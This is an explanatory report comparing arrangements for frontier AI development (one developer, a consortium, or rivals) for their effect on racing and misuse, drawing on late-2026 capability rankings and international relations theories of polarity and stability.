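# One AI developer, a consortium or several rivals: which arrangement limits racing and misuse?

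## What arrangements are possible, and what should they prevent?

Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI systems that anyone can currently build. In late 2026 a few companies do this, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Each decides largely for itself when to start training a new system, how much to test it before sale and whom to sell it to, although governments regulate parts of the business.

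People who work on AI policy disagree about who should develop much more powerful systems. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, though definitions vary. Some want a single company or government project to do all of the most advanced training. Others favour a project that several companies or states own or govern jointly. Still others would keep several rival companies, with or without rules that bind them all.

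The two main dangers are that developers may cut safety work to be first and that people may use the systems to do great harm. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. Merging all the rivals, for example, removes a reason to hurry but also puts a very powerful tool into fewer hands. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad.

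### Terms

A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best AI system is at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, qualify by any current measure. The term excludes a company whose chatbot is decent but two years behind theirs.

A *pole* is an actor strong enough that the others must plan around it. The term comes from international relations, where the poles are great powers and a system's *polarity* is the number of poles it has. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Here a pole can be a state or a frontier developer. If Google brings a release forward because it expects one from OpenAI, Google is treating OpenAI as a pole.

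*Racing* means developing faster, or with less safety work, than the developers would jointly choose, because each fears being overtaken. Suppose two companies would both prefer three months of testing before a release, but each stops after one month because it expects the other to do the same. A company that hurries when it has no close rival may be reckless, but it is not racing in this sense, and changing the number of developers will not make it more careful.

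*Misuse* is deliberate harm done with an AI system, either by outsiders who obtain it or by the people who control it. The familiar example is a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, but officials who use the national AI project they run to seize power are also misusing it. Any comparison that leaves out such officials will make centralised arrangements look safer than they are.

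*Stability* can mean *restraint*, where the parties do not race or attack, or *durability*, where the arrangement itself lasts. People arguing about AI often switch between the two meanings. Two rivals that both keep to an agreed testing period show restraint, and if their agreement survives a change of management or the arrival of a new competitor, it is also durable. An arrangement can have one property without the other. If a lone developer skips its safety tests year after year and nobody can challenge it, the arrangement is durable but lacks restraint.

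### Five arrangements

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, places the possibilities on a spectrum. At one end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the other, many AI agents, people and mixed groups cooperate through shared protocols and norms. Cases in between include a few governments that each have a nationalised project, or companies and non-profits that share AI initiatives. Dividing the spectrum by who holds control gives five types, which helps in judging actual proposals.

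| Arrangement | Who decides on training | Who has access | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private leader | The company's management | Customers the company accepts | Its board; the state, through general law |
| One national project | The government or a body it appoints | The government first, others as policy allows | Legislature and courts, if they keep real power over the project |
| Consortium | The members, by vote or treaty | The members, then those they license | Any member with a veto |
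| A few developers under a common rule | Each developer, within the limit | Each developer's customers, within the limit | The body that enforces the rule |
| Open competition | Each developer alone | Paying customers, and anyone at all where a developer publishes its model | Each developer, for its own systems only |

One private leader could emerge without anybody planning it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, noted that training a leading model is expensive but serving each additional customer costs very little, so a company's average cost falls as it grows. Scarce talent, data and computing power also push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. Such a leader would control access much as today's companies do, but customers it rejected would have no rival to turn to. Anthropic's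 latest release shows how finely a company can control access. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, is available to all paying subscribers, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply for Mythos 5.2. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model before release. Such tests inform the company's decision but don't give evaluators the power to block a release.

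In a national project, the state makes the same decisions. Forethought expects American developers to work closely with the US government in any case, but argues that fewer projects would mean tighter integration, because the President and other officials have limited attention to divide among them. A government could soften the effect by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, or by barring the project from lobbying and from investing in the media. Forethought objects that such measures may not last. A project that offers access only because policy requires it can reverse the policy, while competing companies must sell good products to survive.

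In a *single project*, only one organisation trains the most capable systems. The private leader and the national project can both be single projects, but a private leader is not one if other companies are training systems of the same class a year behind it.

In a *consortium*, several companies or states jointly own, govern or carry out frontier development. If the members pool their chips and train one system together, the consortium is a single project with several owners. If each member keeps training its own systems and they only vote on limits, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from the fourth type. Anyone who proposes a consortium therefore has to specify which of the two they mean. It also matters whether a member that loses a vote can leave with its staff and chips and train alone. If it can, it has in effect a veto, even if the charter doesn't grant one.

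A *common rule* is a limit that binds every developer. A legal requirement that every company pass the same test before release is a common rule, while one company's promise to run the test is a pledge that doesn't bind its competitors. Forethought mentions government regulation of this kind as a way to temper racing without merging developers. A rule can also apply to a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek proposed something close to that, with regulators treating the producers of the most advanced models much like public utilities and including safety among the required standards.

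Present conditions are nearest to open competition, which differs from the other arrangements in who controls access (see the access column). Some developers publish their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has the weights can run the system. Once they are published, no company chooses who uses the system, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Companies within a country, countries against each other

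The five types apply at two levels. American companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. Forethought rightly treats these as separate races, because a merger at one level need not change the number of competitors at the other. If the US government merged every American developer into one national project, that project would still compete with at least one strong developer in China.

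The term "unipolar" is unclear unless a writer specifies whether it applies to a country or the whole world. A writer might praise the calm of a world with one developer but then propose a national project, which would mean one developer per country. It is unclear how China would respond if American developers merged. Forethought thinks that pooling their computing power might lengthen the American lead, and that China might respond by centralising too.

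The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose Washington and Beijing signed a treaty that capped training in both countries and left their companies otherwise alone. A dozen firms might still compete for customers, but only the two governments would decide how fast capability advances. The theories about great powers in the next section are about states, and whether they hold for companies needs a separate argument.

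### Who leads in late 2026

The most convenient measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute. It combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

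In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When Epoch tried both models on tasks from its own work, neither met its standard for an employee, so first place on an index shows only how a model compares with others. Globaia, a site that redraws Epoch's data, puts Fable 5.2 at 174. The same model scored 65 on a rival scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other companies, with Meta third. The ranking therefore depends on the month and the index, though Anthropic and OpenAI are rarely far from the top.

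Leads have become shorter since GPT-4, which held first place for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Epoch AI then counted 17 successive leading models through June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, an OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model eight times, and the lead passed between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Globaia counted 12 handovers between companies by November. Some handovers are too small to distinguish from noise in the scores. Epoch treats any increase in score as a change of leader, and it refits the whole index as new results come in. One summer edition has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in first place, and a later one has Anthropic's Fable 5 ahead of it by 0.8 points.

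The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. Between January and May 2026 they trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, in Epoch AI's comparison. A gain of 8 points usually takes closer to seven months, but the lag was shorter partly because the frontier rose unusually fast that winter and spring. The lag in computer hacking skills is longer, at six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but that still gives defenders little time to prepare. Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

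The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* considers price as well as quality, and counts the developers that offer the best available performance at some given price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47. So far, the pull towards monopoly that Vipra and Korinek described has not produced one. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because the supply of inputs is more concentrated than the supply of models. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, and three companies had 74 per cent of cloud computing.

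### Counting the poles

Whether the AI industry has two poles or ten depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still force the leader to plan around it. Epoch's data make it possible to put numbers on this. A gap in points becomes a gap in time when one divides it by the yearly rate of progress:

months behind = 12 × (leader's score − developer's score) ÷ points gained per year

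Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024. At these rates, a 2-point gap equals about 1.6 to 1.7 months of progress.

The table applies the formula to each leading developer's best model, using Epoch's scores for releases up to 2 August 2026. The last column repeats the calculation at 29 points a year, a figure Globaia reports from METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at about that pace since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the index.

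| Developer | Country | Best score | Months behind, at 14 points a year | Months behind, at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | 161.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 154.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | 154.4 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Meta | US | 154.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
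| xAI | US | 153.9 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Thinking Machines | US | 150.2 | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| MiniMax | China | 147.8 | 12.6 | 6.1 |

In the 14-point column, if a pole is any developer within one month of the leader, there are two, Anthropic and OpenAI. A four-month window also gives two, but Moonshot misses it by only about two weeks, and within Epoch's margin of error its model could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 months behind. A twelve-month window gives ten poles, six American and four Chinese.

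Merging all the American developers would cut the four-month count from two to one and the twelve-month count from ten to five. Among states, there is one pole in the four-month window and two in the twelve-month window. The table could therefore support describing the present situation as either unipolar or a crowded field.

At 29 points a year, the one-month count is still two, but the four-month count rises to eight and the twelve-month count to at least 13, with Nvidia and the French company Mistral now included. The counts rise because a given gap in points represents less time when progress is faster. They assume that the followers keep pace, and METR's figure describes only one company, so the column is best read as a test of how much the count depends on the assumed rate of progress.

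Google shows another weakness of narrow windows. In August its best scored model was from February, so the company was nearly seven months behind and fell outside a four-month window. By November it had released the model that Fable 5.2 had to beat on the Artificial Analysis index. Scores cover only released models, but rivals must also plan for what a company with Google's money and chips may release next.

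How far behind the leader a developer can be and still count depends on the danger. For racing, the limit is roughly the length of the proposed delay, so a leader that wants to stop for four months of safety work has to worry about everyone who could catch up in four months. For misuse, the count must include every developer whose system could do the harm in question, even those further behind. A developer that is a year behind the leader but publishes its weights can matter more than one in second place that guards its system closely.

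## What does international relations theory say about the number of powers and stability?

International relations scholars began arguing about this question in earnest in the early 1960s. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had dominated world politics for more than fifteen years without fighting each other. Some scholars thought the peace had lasted because there were only two great powers, while others believed the world would be safer with more.

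Most of the theories start from *anarchy*, which here means that no authority above the states can enforce their agreements or rescue them from attack. Each state has to protect itself, and how it does so depends partly on how many others are strong enough to hurt it. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, developed this idea into a theory called neorealism. The P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* explains that he borrowed from microeconomics, treating states like firms and the international system like a market.

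Hans Morgenthau, the foremost realist of the older school, doubted that such a theory was possible. As Waltz recalls in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Morgenthau liked to quote Pascal's remark that the history of the world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been a bit shorter. If such small accidents decide events, the number of powers explains little. Waltz responded with a more modest claim, that the number of powers cannot be used to predict which war will start or when, but that it gives states incentives that make some outcomes more likely.

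Scholars in this literature also define "stability" differently. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) traces how Waltz changed his definition. In 1964 Waltz called a system stable if it lasted and adjusted peacefully. By 1979 he meant only durability, and in 1993 he called the earlier definition a mistake. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) returned to the 1964 definition. Other authors build their preferred number of powers into the definition. For Karl Deutsch and David Singer, whose case for many powers appears below, a system is stable only if no single nation becomes dominant, so a peaceful world under one power would be unstable by definition.

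### Two powers

Waltz's 1964 essay *The Stability of a Bipolar World* gives four reasons why two powers should manage their rivalry without a major war. With only two powers, a gain for one anywhere is a loss for the other, so both watch the whole world and neither is likely to misjudge how much the other cares about a distant region. They also compete over more things, such as economic growth and technology, so they notice changes early. Crises recur, which Waltz took as a good sign because a crisis means that somebody has resisted a move instead of letting it pass. Finally, both are so much stronger than everyone else that they can absorb large shocks. For example, the balance between the superpowers survived the United States' "loss" of China to communism in 1949.

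In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz put more weight on alliances. Where several states have similar strength, each depends on allies for much of its security and can't be sure they will help. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, so when Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany followed. Two superpowers depend mainly on their own arms and industry, which they control and a rival can measure fairly well. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) again argued that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of states grows, and that the cohesion of a coalition is hard to estimate.

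Waltz accepted that in a world with two powers, each overreacts because it treats every event as a move by the other. He thought this less dangerous than the miscalculation typical of a world with many powers, since overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and leads to limited wars. But the limited wars of the Cold War included Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions of people. Monteiro similarly complains that scholars often took the low risk of war between the superpowers to mean that the whole system was peaceful.

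### Many powers

Deutsch and Singer (1964) concluded the opposite, that war should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. They gave two mechanisms, both based on simple counts.

Among n actors there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair may quarrel or cooperate. When many states deal with one another, two that disagree about a border may need each other on trade, and the next dispute may put them on the same side. These overlapping ties keep disputes from repeatedly dividing states into the same two camps. Tight alliances weaken this effect because a state in a bloc is less free to deal with outsiders, so five powers locked into two blocs behave much like two powers.

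The other mechanism is attention. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a dispute can escalate to war only if a government devotes some minimum share of its attention to the rival. In a system of n powers, a state that divides its attention equally can give each of the others a share of 1/(n−1). If the minimum were 30 per cent, states could still reach it in a system of three powers but not in one of five. If it were 10 per cent, it would take twelve equal powers to bring every share below it. Deutsch and Singer applied similar reasoning to arms races, where a state needs to match only the part of a rival's new weapons that is aimed at it.

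| Actors | Pairs, n(n−1)/2 | Attention to each other actor, 1/(n−1) | Pairs × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |

The last column shows how much the argument depends on that minimum. If the risk of war within a pair fell in proportion to attention, with no threshold, the expected number of wars in the whole system would rise as powers were added, because the number of pairs multiplied by the share of attention is n/2. Five powers would have two and a half times as many expected wars as two. Each state's own risk would stay the same, because it would have more rivals but a smaller risk with each. Extra powers make the system more peaceful only if the risk in each pair falls faster than attention does, through a threshold or cross-cutting ties.

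The assumption that states divide their attention equally among other powers is also doubtful. After losing the war of 1870–71, France watched Germany far more closely than Spain, and other powers did little to distract it.

Deutsch and Singer did not expect a world of many powers to last forever, because under balance-of-power rules states occasionally eliminate one another, and over a long enough period their number shrinks. They still judged tight bipolarity much less stable in both the short and the long run. They hoped that if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a shift to more powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order.

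Waltz himself thought three was a bad number of powers because two can combine against the third. Randall Schweller develops this idea in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998). Schweller counts a state as a pole if it has more than half the military capability of the strongest state. By that measure there were three poles on the eve of the Second World War: Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. If all three are equally strong, any two outweigh the third by two to one. Whether they attack it depends on what they want. If only one state wants to overturn the existing order, the other two will probably resist it. If two do, they can cooperate and divide what they take, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in Poland in 1939. Schweller's point also applies beyond three powers, because the same number of powers with the same strengths can be safe or very dangerous depending on their aims.

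### One dominant power

Wohlforth argued that American dominance after the Soviet collapse would be both durable and peaceful, although most theorists expected other states to balance against the United States before long. In his view, the American lead was so large that no state would be able to challenge it for decades, so great powers no longer had reason to fight over who would lead the system, as they had in the past. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among the next tier of states. Since everyone knew which side would win once it intervened, those states had little reason to fight or to arm heavily against one another. They also had less to lose by joining the United States than by opposing it. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw.

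Monteiro accepts that a system with one great power cannot, by definition, have a war between great powers. But the dominant state can still attack a weaker one, and weaker states can fight each other. Which is more likely depends on the dominant state's strategy.

If the dominant state defends the status quo, most states will accommodate it, but a few small states that already have a grievance, or a hostile neighbour allied with the dominant state, will not. Such a state could look for a sponsor if there were two or more great powers, but when there is only one it must arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The dominant state then has a reason to strike before the weapons are ready. War can also start when a small state tests how much change the dominant state will tolerate and guesses wrong, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Monteiro quotes the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq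 Aziz, lamenting after the defeat that "We don't have a patron anymore."

If the dominant state tries to change the status quo in its own favour, it makes demands that threaten other governments' survival. Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American officials that they had nuclear weapons. If the dominant state disengages, it avoids wars of its own, but the powers in each region are left to compete without a leader.

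Monteiro's argument is stronger in logic than in evidence. He acknowledges that the unipolar era is too short to test these mechanisms, and the United States never disengaged globally, so the part of his argument about disengagement has no cases. He cites the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which broke out in 1999 while American forces were busy in Kosovo. But Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier, and he concedes that the timing may have been a coincidence. Still, he has found a real gap in Wohlforth's case. Wohlforth assumes that the dominant state will keep choosing to protect the existing order, but a state can be dominant without doing so.

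*Hegemonic stability theory* is an older argument for a single leader that began in economics. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs a stabiliser, a country that keeps its market open to distressed sellers, goes on lending when others stop and supports banks in a panic. He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer do this and the United States was not yet willing. Such stability is a *public good* because countries benefit from it whether or not they pay, so each prefers to let others pay. But a country large enough to gain more than the whole cost will provide it anyway.

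Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a small group of states can also keep order. Suppose keeping order costs 50 and brings the world benefits worth 100. A leader that receives 60 of the 100 will pay the full cost alone. If the leader weakens and three states now receive 30 each, none will pay 50 alone, but all three gain if they split the cost at about 17 each. Even two of them could cover it at 25 each, which weakens the arrangement because each of the three hopes the other two will pay. Snidal also objected that a leader can force others to contribute or keep most of the benefits for itself, so it may provide order without being the benefactor that Kindleberger described.

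Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that states have reasons to maintain international institutions even after the leading power declines. Institutions are hard to create but comparatively easy to maintain, and they supply information, make cheating easier to spot and save members from negotiating every issue afresh. If Keohane is right, a dominant power may matter most when the rules are first written. His main cases are trade, money and oil among allied countries, so his argument is less persuasive for rivals who fear attack.

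### When one power overtakes another

A.F.K. Organski thought the main danger came from shifts in power between states, rather than from the number of powers. According to his *power transition theory* (1958), a dominant state sits at the top of an international hierarchy and maintains an order that suits it. Countries industrialise at different times and grow at different rates, so new powers keep rising. According to a summary of the theory on E-International Relations, an academic website, war is most likely when a rising power that is dissatisfied with the order equals or overtakes the dominant state.

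Balance-of-power theorists usually think that equally strong states are cautious, because neither can expect an easy victory. Organski thought equality was dangerous because both sides could expect to win. Under his theory, an arrangement is safe if one state is clearly superior, or if two equal states are both content with the existing rules. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war. Power transition theorists say this was because it was broadly satisfied with the order Britain had built.

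Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on pairs of leading powers since 1860. They found no major war in the ten cases where neither power overtook the other, and war in five of the ten where one did. In this small sample, overtaking was necessary for a major war but not sufficient. The theory relies on dissatisfaction to explain why only half of the overtakings led to war, but dissatisfaction is hard to measure without looking at who ended up fighting.

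Robert Gilpin argues in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that states try to change the international system when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. As the leading state's costs of keeping order rise and other states grow faster, the distribution of power stops matching the distribution of privileges. The P2P Foundation describes war in Gilpin's account as the resolution of this mismatch. The winner writes new rules, and the cycle starts again. On this account, a single dominant power can keep the peace for a long time, but the costs of doing so contribute to its decline, which can lead to war.

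### Cooperation and the security dilemma

The theories so far are mostly about when states fight. Kenneth Oye's *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986) examines when they cooperate, and finds that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. With each additional party, finding a deal that suits everyone and monitoring compliance take more effort, and somebody is more likely to break the agreement for reasons of their own. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 81 per cent with two parties, 73 per cent with three and 59 per cent with five.

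Punishing violations also gets harder as the number of countries grows. When there are only two, each can respond to a violation by withholding its own cooperation until the other complies again. In a larger group, a member that stops cooperating to punish one cheat also hurts all those who complied. A targeted penalty burdens the member that imposes it but benefits the whole group, so each member has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else.

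Deutsch and Singer thought that the increase in pairs of states made the system more stable, but for Oye it meant more relationships to monitor. The two claims are compatible, because states with many rivals could be slow to fight any one of them and also bad at agreeing on limits. Oye noted that governments can reduce the problem by negotiating in smaller groups and extending the result later. He also thought cooperation depends on three conditions: the number of states, how much each gains by cheating, and how much each values future dealings with the others.

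Robert Jervis explained why even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. In the *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond, and everyone may finish worse off. Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a state that builds fortifications shows that it doesn't plan to invade. The problem is worst when attack has the advantage, which makes waiting dangerous, and defensive forces look the same as offensive ones.

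Jervis suggested measuring how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If the amount is one dollar or less, two states with equal budgets can both be safe. If it is two dollars, each needs twice the other's budget, which is impossible, and they will keep trying to outspend each other.

The effect of adding powers depends on whether threats combine, as in Schweller's case of three, or divide, as Deutsch and Singer assumed. If each of n equal states fears that all the others might combine against it, it needs r to be no more than 1/(n−1), which is 50 cents with three states and 25 cents with five. If each rival instead divides its forces evenly among all the others, the forces facing any one state add up to a single rival's budget, and the limit is back at one dollar for any n. Under one dominant power, a weak state faces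 a budget many times its own and needs a very cheap defence. Nuclear deterrence comes closest to this, which fits Monteiro's expectation that states resisting the leader will try to acquire nuclear weapons.

### The statistical evidence

Monteiro uses the Correlates of War database to count interstate wars from 1816 to 2011 that involved at least one great power. His basic unit is the *great power year*, one year in the life of one great power. The last two rows of the table below give his figures recalculated per calendar year.

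| | Many powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

By Monteiro's measures, the world with one great power looks by far the most warlike. Per calendar year, however, new wars were most frequent in the period with many powers, at about one every four years, compared with one every five and a half years under one power and one every fifteen under two. The ranking changes because the period with many powers had about six at a time, so dividing by great power years shrinks its rate to about a sixth. Monteiro's measure is better for judging how often a given great power goes to war, and the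 calendar measure is better for judging how often the world sees a war involving a great power. Neither accounts for severity, so the Second World War and the bombing campaign over Kosovo count as one war each.

Other tests have found effects in different directions. Haas (1970) studied 21 regional systems from several centuries and found more wars and more casualties where there were many powers, but longer wars where there were two. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) compared the concentration of population, industry and military strength among the major powers with the amount of war in each five-year period between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield (1992), using data for roughly the same period, found that wars among major powers were most common at middling levels of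 concentration. If he is right, that would explain why studies that looked for a linear relationship got different results for different periods.

These numbers also come from very few cases. The comparison between one power and two in Monteiro's data depends on seven wars. If the underlying rate had been the same throughout 1946–2011, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance of at least four of the seven falling in the last 22 years. The gap between many powers and two is harder to attribute to chance, but bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived almost together, and no statistical method can separate their effects using only one such period. The wars are not independent either, since the settlement of the First World War helped to cause the Second.

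Researchers disagree on how to count the powers. Europe in 1914 had at least five great powers in two alliances, so researchers call it multipolar if they count states and bipolar if they count blocs. They also disagree about the present. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, while Shifrinson, replying in *Foreign Affairs*, looked at the same indicators and called unipolarity "an artifact of the past." The historical record rules out the claim that any one number guarantees peace, but it is too thin to show which number is best.

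### Common ground

Balance-of-power and power transition theorists hold opposite views on whether equal power is stabilizing, but both regard shifts in the distribution of power as dangerous, according to E-International Relations. Wohlforth is optimistic about a world with one dominant power largely because he expects no rapid shift. Moving from one number of powers to another may therefore be riskier than keeping either number.

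These theorists also agree that states get into trouble when they misread one another's strength or intentions, but they disagree about which number of powers makes misreading likely. Waltz thinks it is least likely with two powers, while Monteiro thinks it is most likely with one, because so little constrains what that power does next. Jervis's conditions apply whatever the number of powers, and states can improve them by choosing plainly defensive forces or letting other states inspect their forces.

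None of these authors thinks that the number of powers alone determines the outcome. Waltz left the choice of policy to governments, and Schweller, Organski and Monteiro had to consider what the strong states want before they could predict who would fight.

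## Do these theories carry over from states to AI companies?

Waltz modelled states on firms competing in a market, but he left out the courts, where a firm can sue a rival that breaks a contract. Firms can also go bankrupt or buy one another. Anyone who applies his theory to AI companies has to account for the courts and for several other facts about companies that have no equivalent among states.

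### Companies answer to governments, courts and owners

States arm because nobody is sure to rescue them. If OpenAI's engineers broke into Anthropic's data centre, the police would investigate, so Anthropic doesn't need its own hackers to retaliate. Theories that derive conflict from anarchy, above all Waltz's, therefore apply less well to companies within one country. Oye's account of cooperation carries over better because it concerns the incentive to cheat, which companies also have and which a government can reduce by fining cheats.

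But the government has to be willing to act. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much but often return to this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. States reason the same way under anarchy, where no higher authority can enforce rules on them.

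Governments often hold back from regulating AI companies because of their own rivalries with other states. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how American politicians and lobbyists cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that this is hard to do beyond a state's borders. Two American companies can therefore end up in something close to anarchy, with little regulation, because their government believes that no higher authority can restrain its rivals.

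### Companies merge, fail and split

Waltz argues that a system of two great powers is durable, and Wohlforth argues the same for a system of one. These claims carry over poorly to AI companies, because the number of leading companies can change more easily. Great powers rarely disappear without a war or an internal collapse, but two leading companies can become one through a merger, or three when investors back a departing team. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic.

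Balance-of-power theory also applies less well to companies. A weak state resists being absorbed, but a weak company's shareholders may welcome a takeover at a good price. Schweller's emphasis on aims still applies, because a company content to sell office software behaves differently from one that would risk everything to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

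Failure also harms a company's owners less than conquest harms a nation. The staff find other jobs, and the shareholders lose only what they invested. That should make companies less desperate than threatened states. But shareholders also keep the gains from a successful gamble and escape most of the losses if it fails and harms outsiders. None of the theories about great powers covers this incentive to gamble.

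### The lead changes within weeks or months

In under two and a half years, AI companies have overtaken one another almost as often as the great powers in Organski and Kugler's study did in more than a century. This could mean two things for power transition theory.

On one reading, the theory applies more strongly to AI companies than to states, because some challenger is nearly always about to catch up with the leader. A company that has just lost first place wants to release its next model sooner, and the new leader expects it to.

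On the other reading, the theory applies less well to AI companies because no single overtaking is decisive. A company that leads for seven weeks can't write the rules as Organski's dominant state does, and the company it displaced can wait for its own next model. In the RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect leads between major powers to be too brief and uncertain to make dramatic action worthwhile. If each of the nine handovers between companies had carried the one-in-two risk of disaster that Organski and Kugler found among states, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them would have been 1 in 512. Most of these overtakings were evidently nothing like Germany's overtaking of Britain, although some may have led a company to cut a safety test short.

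The choice between the readings depends on whether a future lead could be decisive. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line. They think that even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, a lasting advantage would require exponential returns, whereas technologies usually bring diminishing returns. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of such self-improvement more seriously and suggest that AI coding agents may already show its early stages.

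A lead of the same length can become more dangerous if progress speeds up. At the recent pace, seven weeks of progress adds about 2 points on Epoch's index. If progress became ten times faster, seven weeks would add 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart. The second reading therefore fits the record so far, and the first could fit a period of much faster progress. Companies won't know in advance which change of leader will matter, so the fear behind the first reading can influence them now.

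### Ideas, staff and models move between rivals

Building an AI model helps rival developers build their own far more than building a tank helps a rival state. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson note that the release proved the approach could work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals also use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Staff also take ideas with them when they change employers, and a spy who stole a model's weights could copy the model without knowing how it was made.

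If rivals match 80 per cent of every advance within a few months, a leader that gains 10 points will end up only 2 points further ahead, and everyone else will be 8 points more capable. This would undermine both Wohlforth's case for one dominant power, which requires a lead too large to challenge, and Waltz's claim that a great power can rely on strength it builds and controls itself.

Some technologies spread slowly to rivals. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process for printing the most advanced chips), where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how. Dominance based on chips could therefore outlast dominance based on algorithms.

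Kindleberger's theory, in which a leader supplies a public good, may even apply better to AI companies because their research leaks. If safety methods spread as easily as other AI research, a leader that developed them would also protect people who use its rivals' systems. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research for a related reason: it would make the first developer of superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

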